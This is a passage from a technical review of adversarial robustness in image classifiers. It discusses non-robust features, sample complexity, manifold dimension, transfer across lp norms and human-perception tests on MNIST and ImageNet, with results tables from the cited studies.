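4. Train a new network on this set only, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

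They chose the new labels either at random or by a fixed rule, under which all frogs might become trucks.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Nearly every label in the new sets looks wrong to a person. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible content would classify every frog in the test set as a truck. The trained network instead scored far above the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the new class.

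This would explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since two networks trained on similar images learn many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs, and the designs that learned more from the altered images were fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the perturbations also carry faint traces of robust features, which account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label experiment. But according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Goh found no evidence of leakage under the fixed rule, so the more surprising fixed-rule result stands.

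In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit faults in a single classifier rather than patterns in the data. These examples don't transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability.

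Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a real feature should be useful for more than one kind of learning. They trained networks on images restricted to robust or non-robust features, using one method that needs labels and three that don't, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods.

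These results limit what non-robust features can explain, but they don't refute the mislabelling experiment. The non-robust images of Li and colleagues look like random photographs, and only a faint pattern in each matches the label. Training without labels does little to make a model learn that pattern, which may help to predict the label even if it is useless for describing the picture.

Li and colleagues cast more doubt on another experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images to keep only the features that a robust network uses. Ilyas and colleagues reported that ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, but Li and colleagues measured much lower robustness with AutoAttack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual one, such a classifier kept 12.37% accuracy in one case, and a network first trained without labels kept only 0.23%. Removing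 non-robust features from the images is evidently not enough, so part of the vulnerability must come from the networks or their training.

A classification problem can have non-robust features without forcing a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe one in which ordinary training relies on such features, but adversarial training finds a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

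### Robust learning needs more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study a problem in which robustness requires more training examples rather than a loss of accuracy. In a simple version, every image of the first class is a fixed pattern of d values, each +1 or −1, plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. Images of the second class have the opposite pattern plus noise. A linear classifier can learn the pattern by reversing the signs of the second-class training images and then averaging all the training images.

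Take d = 3,072, σ = 3.7 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. The accuracy then works out roughly as follows:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

After one training image, each weight is the true value of +1 or −1 plus a lot of noise. On a new image the effects of this noise mostly cancel, and the score of the correct class averages 1 per pixel value. But an ℓ∞ attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which the noise increases. The average absolute value is about 3.1, so with ε = 0.5 the attacker can lower the score by about 1.5 per pixel value, which is more than enough to change the label. With ten training images, the average absolute value falls to about 1.3, and the attacker can lower the score by only about 0.6 per pixel value.

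In the general result, the noise can grow in proportion to d^(1/4), where d is the number of values. One image is still enough for high clean accuracy, but robust accuracy needs at least on the order of √d images, according to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023). By this rule, robust learning would need about seven times as many images for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10. The rule gives only a rate of growth, and it assumes that the noise in each pixel is independent of the rest, which is not true of photographs.

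Still, the large gains from extra training images fit the broad prediction. A shortage of examples would also explain why clean and robust accuracy have risen together, since with enough images neither has to fall for the other to rise.

### Small errors in high dimensions

Some researchers argue that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions, however much data there is. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reviews several such papers. Many such arguments rely on concentration of measure, which means that high-dimensional distributions tend to have most of their probability close to any set whose probability isn't extremely small.

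The normal distribution gives an exact version. Suppose that an image's values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that a classifier gets 1% of images wrong. Then at least half of all images lie within an ℓ2 distance of 2.33σ of a misclassified image, however the errors are arranged. This limit is reached when all the errors lie beyond a flat boundary, as in the worst case for randomised smoothing. The distance is very small compared with the roughly 55σ between a typical image with 3,072 values and the centre of the distribution. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only roughly doubles it, to 4.75σ.

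This holds for every classifier, so no training method could avoid it if photographs followed such a distribution. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is about 2σ. Under the independence assumption, a classifier with 75.2% clean accuracy could be robust on at most 9% of images at that budget. The smoothed classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues has that clean accuracy, yet its certified accuracy is 62.8%.

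The theorem is correct, so the assumption must be wrong for these images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Other versions of the argument assume other distributions, such as points spread evenly over a sphere, and those assumptions also need checking against real data. High dimension helps an attacker, as the linear case showed, but these arguments don't prove that robust image classifiers are impossible.

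### How much of image space does a class fill?

Salvatore and colleagues also blame high dimension, but they mean the dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class such as "cat" as the set of all inputs that the network gives that label with a probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they start from random noise and repeatedly change the image to raise the probability of "cat" until it passes 0.9. With an ordinary network, the resulting images still look like noise.

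They estimate the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their main directions of variation:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10. If one of those ten directions has nine times the variance of each of the others, the ratio is 3.6. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 2⁻ᵈ. That probability is a half on a line and less than one in a thousand in ten dimensions. This method needs very many samples when d is large, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

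| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to a class by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Assigned to a class by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Real photographs of a class | about 10 | about 20 |

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and by the first estimate the ordinary network's "cats" spread through almost all of them. The same happens with larger images. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the participation ratio is over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. For CLIP, the set for a string of random letters was about as large as the sets for real descriptions.

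Salvatore and colleagues propose that this is why adversarial examples exist. If the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog must be close to it. They illustrate this by placing an ellipsoid of dimension d at random in the image space. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when d is 3,072, the dimension of the whole space.

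That is a large drop, but not enough to explain real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of about 7, while the usual ℓ∞ budget allows a change of at most 1.74 in ℓ2 distance. Real networks must have some further weakness that brings the wrong class so close.

### Does the dimension cause the vulnerability?

The explanation predicts that more robust networks have sets of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and found a clear negative correlation between robustness and dimension, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce this dimension. The distance from random noise to the sets also grew as their dimension fell. A similar pattern appeared on ImageNet.

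A few samples from the most robust networks look right to people. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and the participation ratios for those classes were unusually low, between 80 and 140. The researchers left out networks that mask their gradients, and sampling failed for one class in each of two other networks, but these gaps seem too small to explain the correlation.

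The method itself could explain much of this link. All the samples begin as random noise, which varies about equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change is enough to make it classify the noise as a "cat", so the samples keep nearly all of the noise's variation. A robust network requires much larger changes, which tend to be alike within a class. The network's vulnerability would then cause the high participation ratio rather than result from it.

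The threshold of 0.9 adds to the problem. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60–70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. A sample therefore passes the threshold only if the robust network is far more confident about it than about most real photographs. Multiplying a network's scores by a constant greater than 1 would enlarge the set above 0.9 without changing any predicted labels, so robust accuracy would stay the same.

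Strictly speaking, these sets have the same dimension. A network's probabilities change continuously with the input, so any image with a probability above 0.9 is surrounded by a small ball of images that are also above 0.9. Every such set is therefore 3,072-dimensional, and the participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread. The set of pictures that people recognise as cats is also 3,072-dimensional if people can't see small enough changes. Real photographs are only part of that set, so their low dimension may exaggerate the difference between people and networks.

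One of the 18 networks also fits the theory poorly. It has 43.21% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for the ordinary network, but its participation ratio for frogs is 3,016, almost as high as the ordinary network's average of about 3,060. The ratio is lower for its other classes, down to 1,397 for dogs, but a network can evidently gain a lot of robustness while at least one class stays spread through almost the whole space.

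Researchers could settle the matter better with an experiment than with more correlations. They could train a network to reduce the spread of these sets directly, without adversarial training, and then measure its robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that other training methods could reduce the dimension, but they studied only existing networks.

### Boundaries and crowded features

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist, as Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge. Some think the boundary between two classes may tilt so that it passes very close to the images in directions in which photographs hardly vary, because training images don't show a network where to put the boundary in those directions. Others say that networks fail only on inputs unlike any real photograph, but Salvatore and colleagues cite work that found adversarial examples among realistic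 images too.

Another possible cause is superposition, which Zhao covers as part of interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. A layer can store more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. An attacker can then combine many tiny effects, much as in a linear classifier. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03. If the layer stores 10,000 features, an attacker can shift the reading of one feature by about 2.5 by changing each of the others by 0.01, with signs chosen so that the effects add up.

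If superposition is a major cause, networks with less overlap between features should be harder to attack. Superposition would fit well with Nakkiran's examples, which depend on the faults of a single classifier. The mislabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because training on images that exploit accidental overlaps in one network wouldn't normally help another network recognise real trucks. It could help only if the overlaps reflected something in the photographs, in which case superposition would complement the non-robust features explanation.

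## Does robustness to one ℓp attack carry over to other changes?

Adversarial training in ℓ∞ prepares a network for the changes inside one ball, and the balls of other norms contain mostly different changes. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget, produces an image 1.74 away in ℓ2, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A random point in the ℓ∞ ball is typically about 1.0 away in ℓ2. Conversely, changing a single pixel value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

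The two balls overlap, so an attacker can move up to 254 of the 3,072 values by 8/255 without leaving either. But a perfect ℓ∞ score guarantees ℓ2 robustness only up to a distance of 8/255, or 0.031, which is a sixteenth of the ℓ2 budget. Robustness at larger ℓ2 distances depends on what the network learned.

Experiments have found everything from a large benefit to outright harm. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested digit classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, included ImageNet. The table gives accuracy under changes that the ℓ∞-trained networks had not met in training:

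| Change | Dataset | Ordinary network | ℓ∞-trained network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, budget 20 | ImageNet | 8% | 58% | Shirian and colleagues |
| ℓ2, budget 1.5 | MNIST | 8% | 35% | Schott and colleagues |
| ℓ1, budget 7.8 | CIFAR-10 | 0% | at least 16% | Tramèr and Boneh |
| Rotation by up to 30° and shift by up to 3 pixels | CIFAR-10 | 6% | 9% | Tramèr and Boneh |
| 12 changed pixels | MNIST | 19% | 0% | Schott and colleagues |

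The ImageNet accuracies are calculated from the attack's success rates. The two ImageNet networks also differ in design, but this doesn't explain the gap, since an ordinary vision transformer kept at most 17% accuracy.

### A digit classifier that learned a threshold

Mądry and colleagues trained the ℓ∞ MNIST network in the table at a budget of 0.3. They reported that it also resisted ℓ2 attacks, with good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5, but they had tested it with PGD. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, Schott and colleagues found that the network kept 88% accuracy under a many-step gradient attack, but 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, and 35% under all their ℓ2 attacks combined. ℓ0 attacks fooled it by changing a median of four pixels, compared with nine for an ordinary network.

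The explanation is that nearly every MNIST pixel is close to 0 or 1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to about 0.3 and lower a white one only to about 0.7, so rounding every value to 0 or 1 undoes both changes. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reported that an ordinary network with rounded inputs was about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' network. Schott and colleagues measured a larger difference, 64% for the network with rounded inputs against 88% for Mądry's, but 64% is still high for a network with no adversarial training.

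Rounding gives little protection against ℓ2 attacks. With a budget of 1.5, an attacker can raise nine black pixels to 0.5, and rounding then turns all nine white. The network with rounded inputs kept only 3% accuracy under ℓ2 attack, compared with 8% for the ordinary network.

Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of an ℓ∞-trained network had learned to do much the same thing. Its filters output zero until a pixel value passes a threshold slightly above what the ℓ∞ attacker can reach. An ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient is zero until they get there, so PGD isn't steered towards such changes. This is gradient masking, and it explains why the network had looked so robust in ℓ2. It arose from ordinary PGD training, with no added component.

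Schott and colleagues proposed a different kind of classifier, which has one generative model per digit and chooses the digit whose model can best reproduce the image. It kept 80% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 78% under ℓ0, but only 8% under ℓ∞. A version with rounded inputs kept 77% under ℓ∞ and 82% under ℓ0, but only 39% under ℓ2. Neither version was robust in all three norms, even on handwritten digits. Both run an optimisation loop for every image, which makes their scores hard to trust, as Schott and colleagues partly concede. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 reached only 54% accuracy on clean images.

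### When robustness in one norm rules out another

A network might fail against ℓ1 attacks only because nobody trained it to resist them. Tramèr and Boneh prove that a conflict between robustness to different attacks can also be unavoidable. They use a problem from Tsipras and colleagues in which one strong feature usually equals the label and thousands of others are weak.

With 3,072 weak features, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.108 can reverse all of them but can't flip the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can change the sum of the weak features, which averages 166, by at most 2.

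An input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1 could be a class +1 input after an ℓ∞ attack or a class −1 input after an ℓ1 attack. The two cases have exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, and a classifier's accuracy in one case equals its error rate in the other. The two robust accuracies can therefore add up to at most 100%, a total that a classifier also reaches by always giving the same answer.

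Photographs are much more complicated than the distribution in this proof, and Tramèr and Boneh say that results on such distributions need not mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. But the proof shows that a feature can be robust in one norm and fragile in another. Training against ℓ∞ attacks encourages a network to rely on a few strong local details, which an ℓ1 attack can change within its limit on total change.

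### Training against several norms at once

The obvious remedy is to train on every kind of attack. For each training image, Tramèr and Boneh run one attack per norm, then train either on all the resulting images or only on the one with the highest loss. They test the network on the union of the balls, counting an image as correct only if every attack fails.

They first needed a better ℓ1 attack than PGD, which takes far too many steps because the steepest step in ℓ1 changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient. At each step, their attack, SLIDE, changes a chosen percentage of the pixel values, those with the largest gradients.

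On CIFAR-10, they used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual one, and an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8:

| Trained on | Accuracy on the union of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.1% |
| Both, using all attacks | 59.4% |
| Both, using the strongest attack on each image | 61.1% |

The network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks reached 71.0% against them, and the one trained only on ℓ1 attacks reached 66.2% against those. A network that matched both results could score at most 66.2% on the union, and training on both attacks came within about five points of that. The ℓ1-trained network did much better against ℓ∞ attacks (53.4%) than the ℓ∞-trained network did against ℓ1 attacks, so the choice of training norm matters even when the aim is to cover both.

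Overfitting may account for some of the missing five points. The networks trained on both attacks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest that these networks may have memorised more because they failed to learn features robust to both attacks. Training on more images helped with a single norm and might help here too.

Results were worse on MNIST, where a network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks classified only 52% of images correctly under all three types when the test included attacks that don't use gradients. The network had learned thresholds that resist ℓ∞ attacks but also hide the gradients that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks in training relied on. As a result, much of its training used ineffective attacks.

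In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) found these training methods hard to tune and their results highly variable. Their method, MSD, runs a single attack. At every iteration, it considers a step in each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most, rather than comparing the norms only at the end. MSD consistently did better than the earlier methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

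MSD training still seems to give up some robustness in each norm. Shirian and colleagues attacked an MSD network and an ℓ1 specialist of the same design on CIFAR-10, with a small ℓ1 budget of 4. The attack's success rates imply an accuracy of about 71% for the MSD network and 80% for the specialist, compared with about 4% for an ordinary network. The specialist was also about five points more accurate on clean images, which accounts for a little over half of its lead over the MSD network.

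### ImageNet networks and unseen norms

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained their ImageNet networks only in ℓ∞ at 4/255, but also tested them, along with other groups' networks, at an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75. An ℓ1 budget of 75 is enough to turn 25 black pixels white in a picture of 50,176 pixels. All the networks below trained against ℓ∞ attacks alone:

| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
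| ResNet-50 | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| ViT-S | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

Another group trained the networks in the first two rows for the same number of epochs with the same number of attack steps, and the two ℓ∞ scores differ by only one point. But the small vision transformer (ViT-S) is more than twice as accurate as the ResNet against ℓ2 attacks and more than five times as accurate against ℓ1 attacks. ℓ∞ scores are therefore a poor guide to how networks will compare in another norm unless the networks have similar designs.

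Singh and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with a small stack of convolutions, called a convolutional stem. In a basic training run of ConvNeXt-T, the stem raised ℓ∞ accuracy only from 37.1% to 37.6%, but it raised ℓ2 accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2% and ℓ1 accuracy from 8.8% to 18.6%. They leave the reason as an open question.

Improving ℓ∞ training can make a network less robust to attacks in other norms. When Singh and colleagues added heavier data augmentation to the ConvNeXt without the new stem, its ℓ∞ accuracy rose by 4.9 points, but its ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracy fell by about four points each. With the new stem, the same augmentation raised all three by about five points. Researchers who measured only ℓ∞ accuracy would see almost the same improvement in both networks.

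The ℓ2 and ℓ1 scores may be several points too high because they come from AutoAttack, and Scionis and colleagues found stronger attacks mainly for networks tested on a norm they weren't trained on. Even so, a network's accuracy on the union of the three balls can't exceed its lowest score, so none of the networks in the table could classify more than about a third of the test images correctly everywhere in all three balls.

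### Concentrated and spread-out ℓ1 changes

ℓ1 attacks tend to make large changes to a few values, which an ℓ∞ budget forbids. Shirian and colleagues tested how much the attacks depend on this. They kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and added a limit on the change to any single value, which they tightened from 1 (no real limit) down to 2/255.

Attacks on ordinary networks mostly did not need large changes. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, limits of 32/255 or lower kept a median of 97% of the attack's success. One attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50 succeeded on 89% of the images without a limit and on 85% with a limit of 4/255. Changes within the 4/255 limit all lie inside the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ ball, so a network with perfect ℓ∞ robustness at 4/255 would resist them all. This overlap helps to explain the large gain in the first row of the opening table.

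ℓ∞ training seems to leave the concentrated changes behind. Against an ℓ∞-trained network called XCiT, the same attack lost more than 5% of its success at even the loosest limit tested, 64/255, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. SLIDE kept all its success on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255, but it fooled XCiT on only 6% of the images, compared with 21% for the stronger attack. Its result mostly shows that it missed the concentrated changes.

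The percentages also depend on how well each attack searches. On one ordinary vision transformer, an attack succeeded on 63.5% of the images without a limit and on 78.75% with a limit of 32/255. Every change allowed under the limit is also allowed without it, so the unlimited attack must have missed many adversarial examples. A weak unlimited attack makes the limited one look better, which may account for some of the reported 97%.

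### Rotation, brightness and noise

Small rotations and shifts look harmless but are large in every ℓp norm. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change the values along it from 0 to 1. So, unsurprisingly, ℓ∞ training gave the CIFAR-10 network almost no protection against them. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network had about 0.2% accuracy under these changes, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary network. They also cite earlier work in which ℓ∞ training made networks more vulnerable to rotation, and they prove that the conflict between these two kinds of robustness is also nearly unavoidable in a version of their simple problem. In that version, a shift can move the strong feature to any of 49 places in the image. A classifier can resist shifts by ignoring those places and relying on the weak features, but this leaves it open to ℓ∞ attacks.

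Training directly on rotations gave about 83% accuracy on rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images but 0% against ℓ∞ attacks. Training on both kinds of change gave 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could use either, compared with a possible 71.0%.

But an attacker can also combine the two. A mixture of two ℓp attacks gains nothing against a linear classifier. If a full ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by 0.9 and a full ℓ1 attack lowers it by 0.7, half of each lowers it by 0.8. For the CIFAR-10 network trained on both norms, mixing reduced accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing rotation with ℓ∞ changes did more damage:

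| Dataset | Either rotation or ℓ∞ | Parts of both |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST | 83.8% | 62.6% |

Each mixed attack used only a share of each budget, such as half the allowed rotation and half the allowed ℓ∞ change. In a simpler example from *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, rotating a digit by 20° before a gradient attack evaded both the rounding network and that of Mądry and colleagues. Training therefore has to cover combinations of changes as well as each new kind of change on its own.

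ℓp robustness might help with random noise but not with a change in brightness. Suppose the nearest decision boundary is flat and an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from a CIFAR-10 image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the image by about 5.5, but typically only about 0.1 of that is towards the boundary. Crossing it would take a five-standard-deviation event, which happens less than once in a million tries. Brightening every value by 0.1 also moves the image by 5.5, but always in the same direction. If that direction points straight at the boundary, a change of 2.3/255 per value is enough to cross it. Real boundaries curve, so the exact numbers won't hold, but noise that is independent in every pixel should be the most favourable case for ℓp training.

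Blur, fog and colour changes alter many pixels together, more like brightening than like noise. To make classifiers robust to such corruptions, Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, trained them on random mixtures of simple changes to colours, positions and spatial frequencies, with no attacker choosing the changes. This improved robustness to corruptions that were not in the training set, but here too there was a trade-off with accuracy. Modas also warns that training on rotations of up to 10° may not protect against larger ones. Tramèr and Boneh note that in two studies of common corruptions, no single classifier was best on all of them.

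### Patches

A printed patch is a more extreme version of the concentrated ℓ1 change. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of an ImageNet picture and contains 7,500 values. If each value changes by 0.5, the ℓ1 distance is 3,750, which is 50 times Singh and colleagues' budget, and the ℓ2 distance is 43, which is over 20 times theirs. ℓp training at these budgets does not cover a change that large. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar large, local change when they drew a line across MNIST digits to fool an ℓ∞-trained network.

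An ℓ0 budget large enough for the patch would let the attacker change 7,500 values anywhere in the image, while a patch confines the changes to one area. A patch defence can use this restriction, but training for a general ℓp norm does not, so the network has to solve a harder problem than necessary.

### Perceptual distances

A more general approach replaces the ℓp norm with a distance closer to human judgement. LPIPS, a common choice, feeds two pictures into a trained network and compares the activations in its layers. Shifting a picture slightly can produce a large ℓ2 distance but a small LPIPS distance, so one LPIPS ball can contain small changes of many kinds. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed training against attacks limited by such a distance to defend against kinds of attack not used in training.

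LPIPS can also distinguish between changes with the same ℓp norm. When Shirian and colleagues capped the change to each value at 4/255 in an ℓ1 attack on ImageNet, the median LPIPS distance fell by 68%, although the ℓ1 budget was the same and the attack succeeded nearly as often. They warn that a lower LPIPS distance doesn't prove that people would notice the change less.

A perceptual ball also lacks some advantages of an ℓp ball. Its shape depends on a neural network, so nobody can describe it with a short formula or project onto it exactly, as PGD does with an ℓp ball. The network that measures the distance may have adversarial examples of its own. Mangal and colleagues raised much the same objection to certificates based on a second network.

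## Does an ℓp ball match what people see in an image?

The argument that ℓp robustness is necessary depends on the assumption that people still see the original class in every image in the ball. Several groups have tested this assumption by asking people to classify altered images.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's label for an image but not the label people would give it, because the classifier is too sensitive to something that doesn't matter. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the image changes enough that people would label it differently, but the classifier keeps its original label because it ignores something that does matter. For example, a classifier that labels every image "frog" is never too sensitive, but its label stays the same even if the frog is replaced with a truck.

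Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that ordinary networks are too invariant as well as too sensitive. On MNIST and ImageNet they could change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing a network's hidden activations. They attributed this partly to the cross-entropy loss.

The two errors can be the same mistake reached from different starting points. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier that classifies points by which of two spheres they lie on. The spheres have the same centre in 500 dimensions and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier measures a point's length from only 490 of its coordinates and compares the result with a threshold between 1 and 1.3. It gets nearly every random point right,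 because the other ten coordinates usually add little, but it fails on points on the outer sphere that have much of their length in those ten.

An attacker can reach such a point from elsewhere on the outer sphere by moving along that sphere, which changes the classifier's prediction but not the true label. The attacker can also start from a point on the inner sphere and change only the ten ignored coordinates. In that case the prediction stays the same even though the true label changes. If all the test points lay on the inner sphere, a search for excessive sensitivity would find nothing wrong.

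### How a perfect score can guarantee an error

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different class in x. If the budget ε is at least ε*(x), the ball around x contains an image x* that people see as that other class. A classifier that labels x correctly and gives every image in the ball the same label must then mislabel x*.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 of its 784 pixels change. A classifier that is robust on this digit to any change of up to 25 pixels must label both images as a 3.

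A smaller ball avoids this error but also covers fewer harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which took an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. Any ℓ2 ball large enough to include the noisy goldfinch therefore includes the pineapple too. (Singh and colleagues tested ImageNet networks at an ℓ2 budget of only 2, so this particular pineapple is far outside the ball. Replacing a smaller object would take a smaller change.)

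Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a better measure of distance, one that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, is as hard as classifying perfectly. Given such a distance, one could classify perfectly by keeping a single example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

This is a stricter standard than a robustness test needs. The test requires only that an image's correct label stay the same within the chosen radius, not that every frog be closer to every other frog than to any truck. A small enough ℓp ball can meet that requirement, so it matters whether the budgets researchers use are that small.

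### Redrawing MNIST digits

For MNIST, an ℓ∞ ball often does not match what people see. A stroke drawn at a brightness of 0.4 is plainly visible on a black background and can turn a 1 into a 4. Rounding erases the stroke, so a classifier that rounds its inputs still answers 1, and an ℓ∞ test at 0.4 counts that as a success.

Jacobsen and colleagues, and then Tramèr and colleagues, automated this kind of redrawing:

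1. Take a test digit, such as an 8.
2. Search the training digits of other classes, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size, for one that closely matches it.
3. For an ℓ∞ attack, move each pixel towards the matching digit as far as the budget allows. For an ℓ0 attack, copy over only the groups of pixels that seem to be needed to change the class.

The method doesn't use the classifier under attack, so the same altered digits can test any number of classifiers. The researchers showed 40 people a mix of altered and unaltered digits. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

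| Change | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automatic (typically 25 pixels) | 55% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The two papers are inconsistent about what counts as relabelling. In their text, Jacobsen and colleagues report that at least 70% of people agreed on a new label for 48 of 100 digits under the ℓ0 attack and 14 under the ℓ∞ attack. The table's 55% and 21% probably include digits for which a new label was only the most common answer. The 2020 paper describes the 55 digits as meeting the 70% threshold, but its three groups of ℓ0 digits then add up to 107 instead of 100.

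Even 14% is a lot for a budget of 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues used to train their MNIST network. Yang and colleagues couldn't have found this because they measured distances only between digits in the dataset, which doesn't include the redrawn ones.

### Do robust networks ignore more?

Tramèr and colleagues then gave the relabelled digits to several classifiers. Agreement means that the classifier gave the same new label as people did:

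| Classifier | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ at 0.3 | ℓ∞ at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ at 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 at 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Schott and colleagues' generative classifier | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| The same with rounded inputs | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The undefended network does best in every column, but there are two reasons to give this comparison less weight. The middle column seems to be based on only 21 digits, so the undefended network's 33% is about seven digits. In the 2019 study, the undefended baseline agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 digits and none of the ℓ∞ digits, which is no better than some of the robust classifiers.

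Tramèr and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more controlled experiment, in which they trained a single architecture at ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. As the training budget rose, the network's predictions matched people's labels for the relabelled digits less often. Training also made the network excessively invariant to changes larger than those it was robust to. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under PGD at 0.3, yet its prediction stayed the same after strokes were redrawn at 0.3 and 0.4 more often than an undefended network's did.

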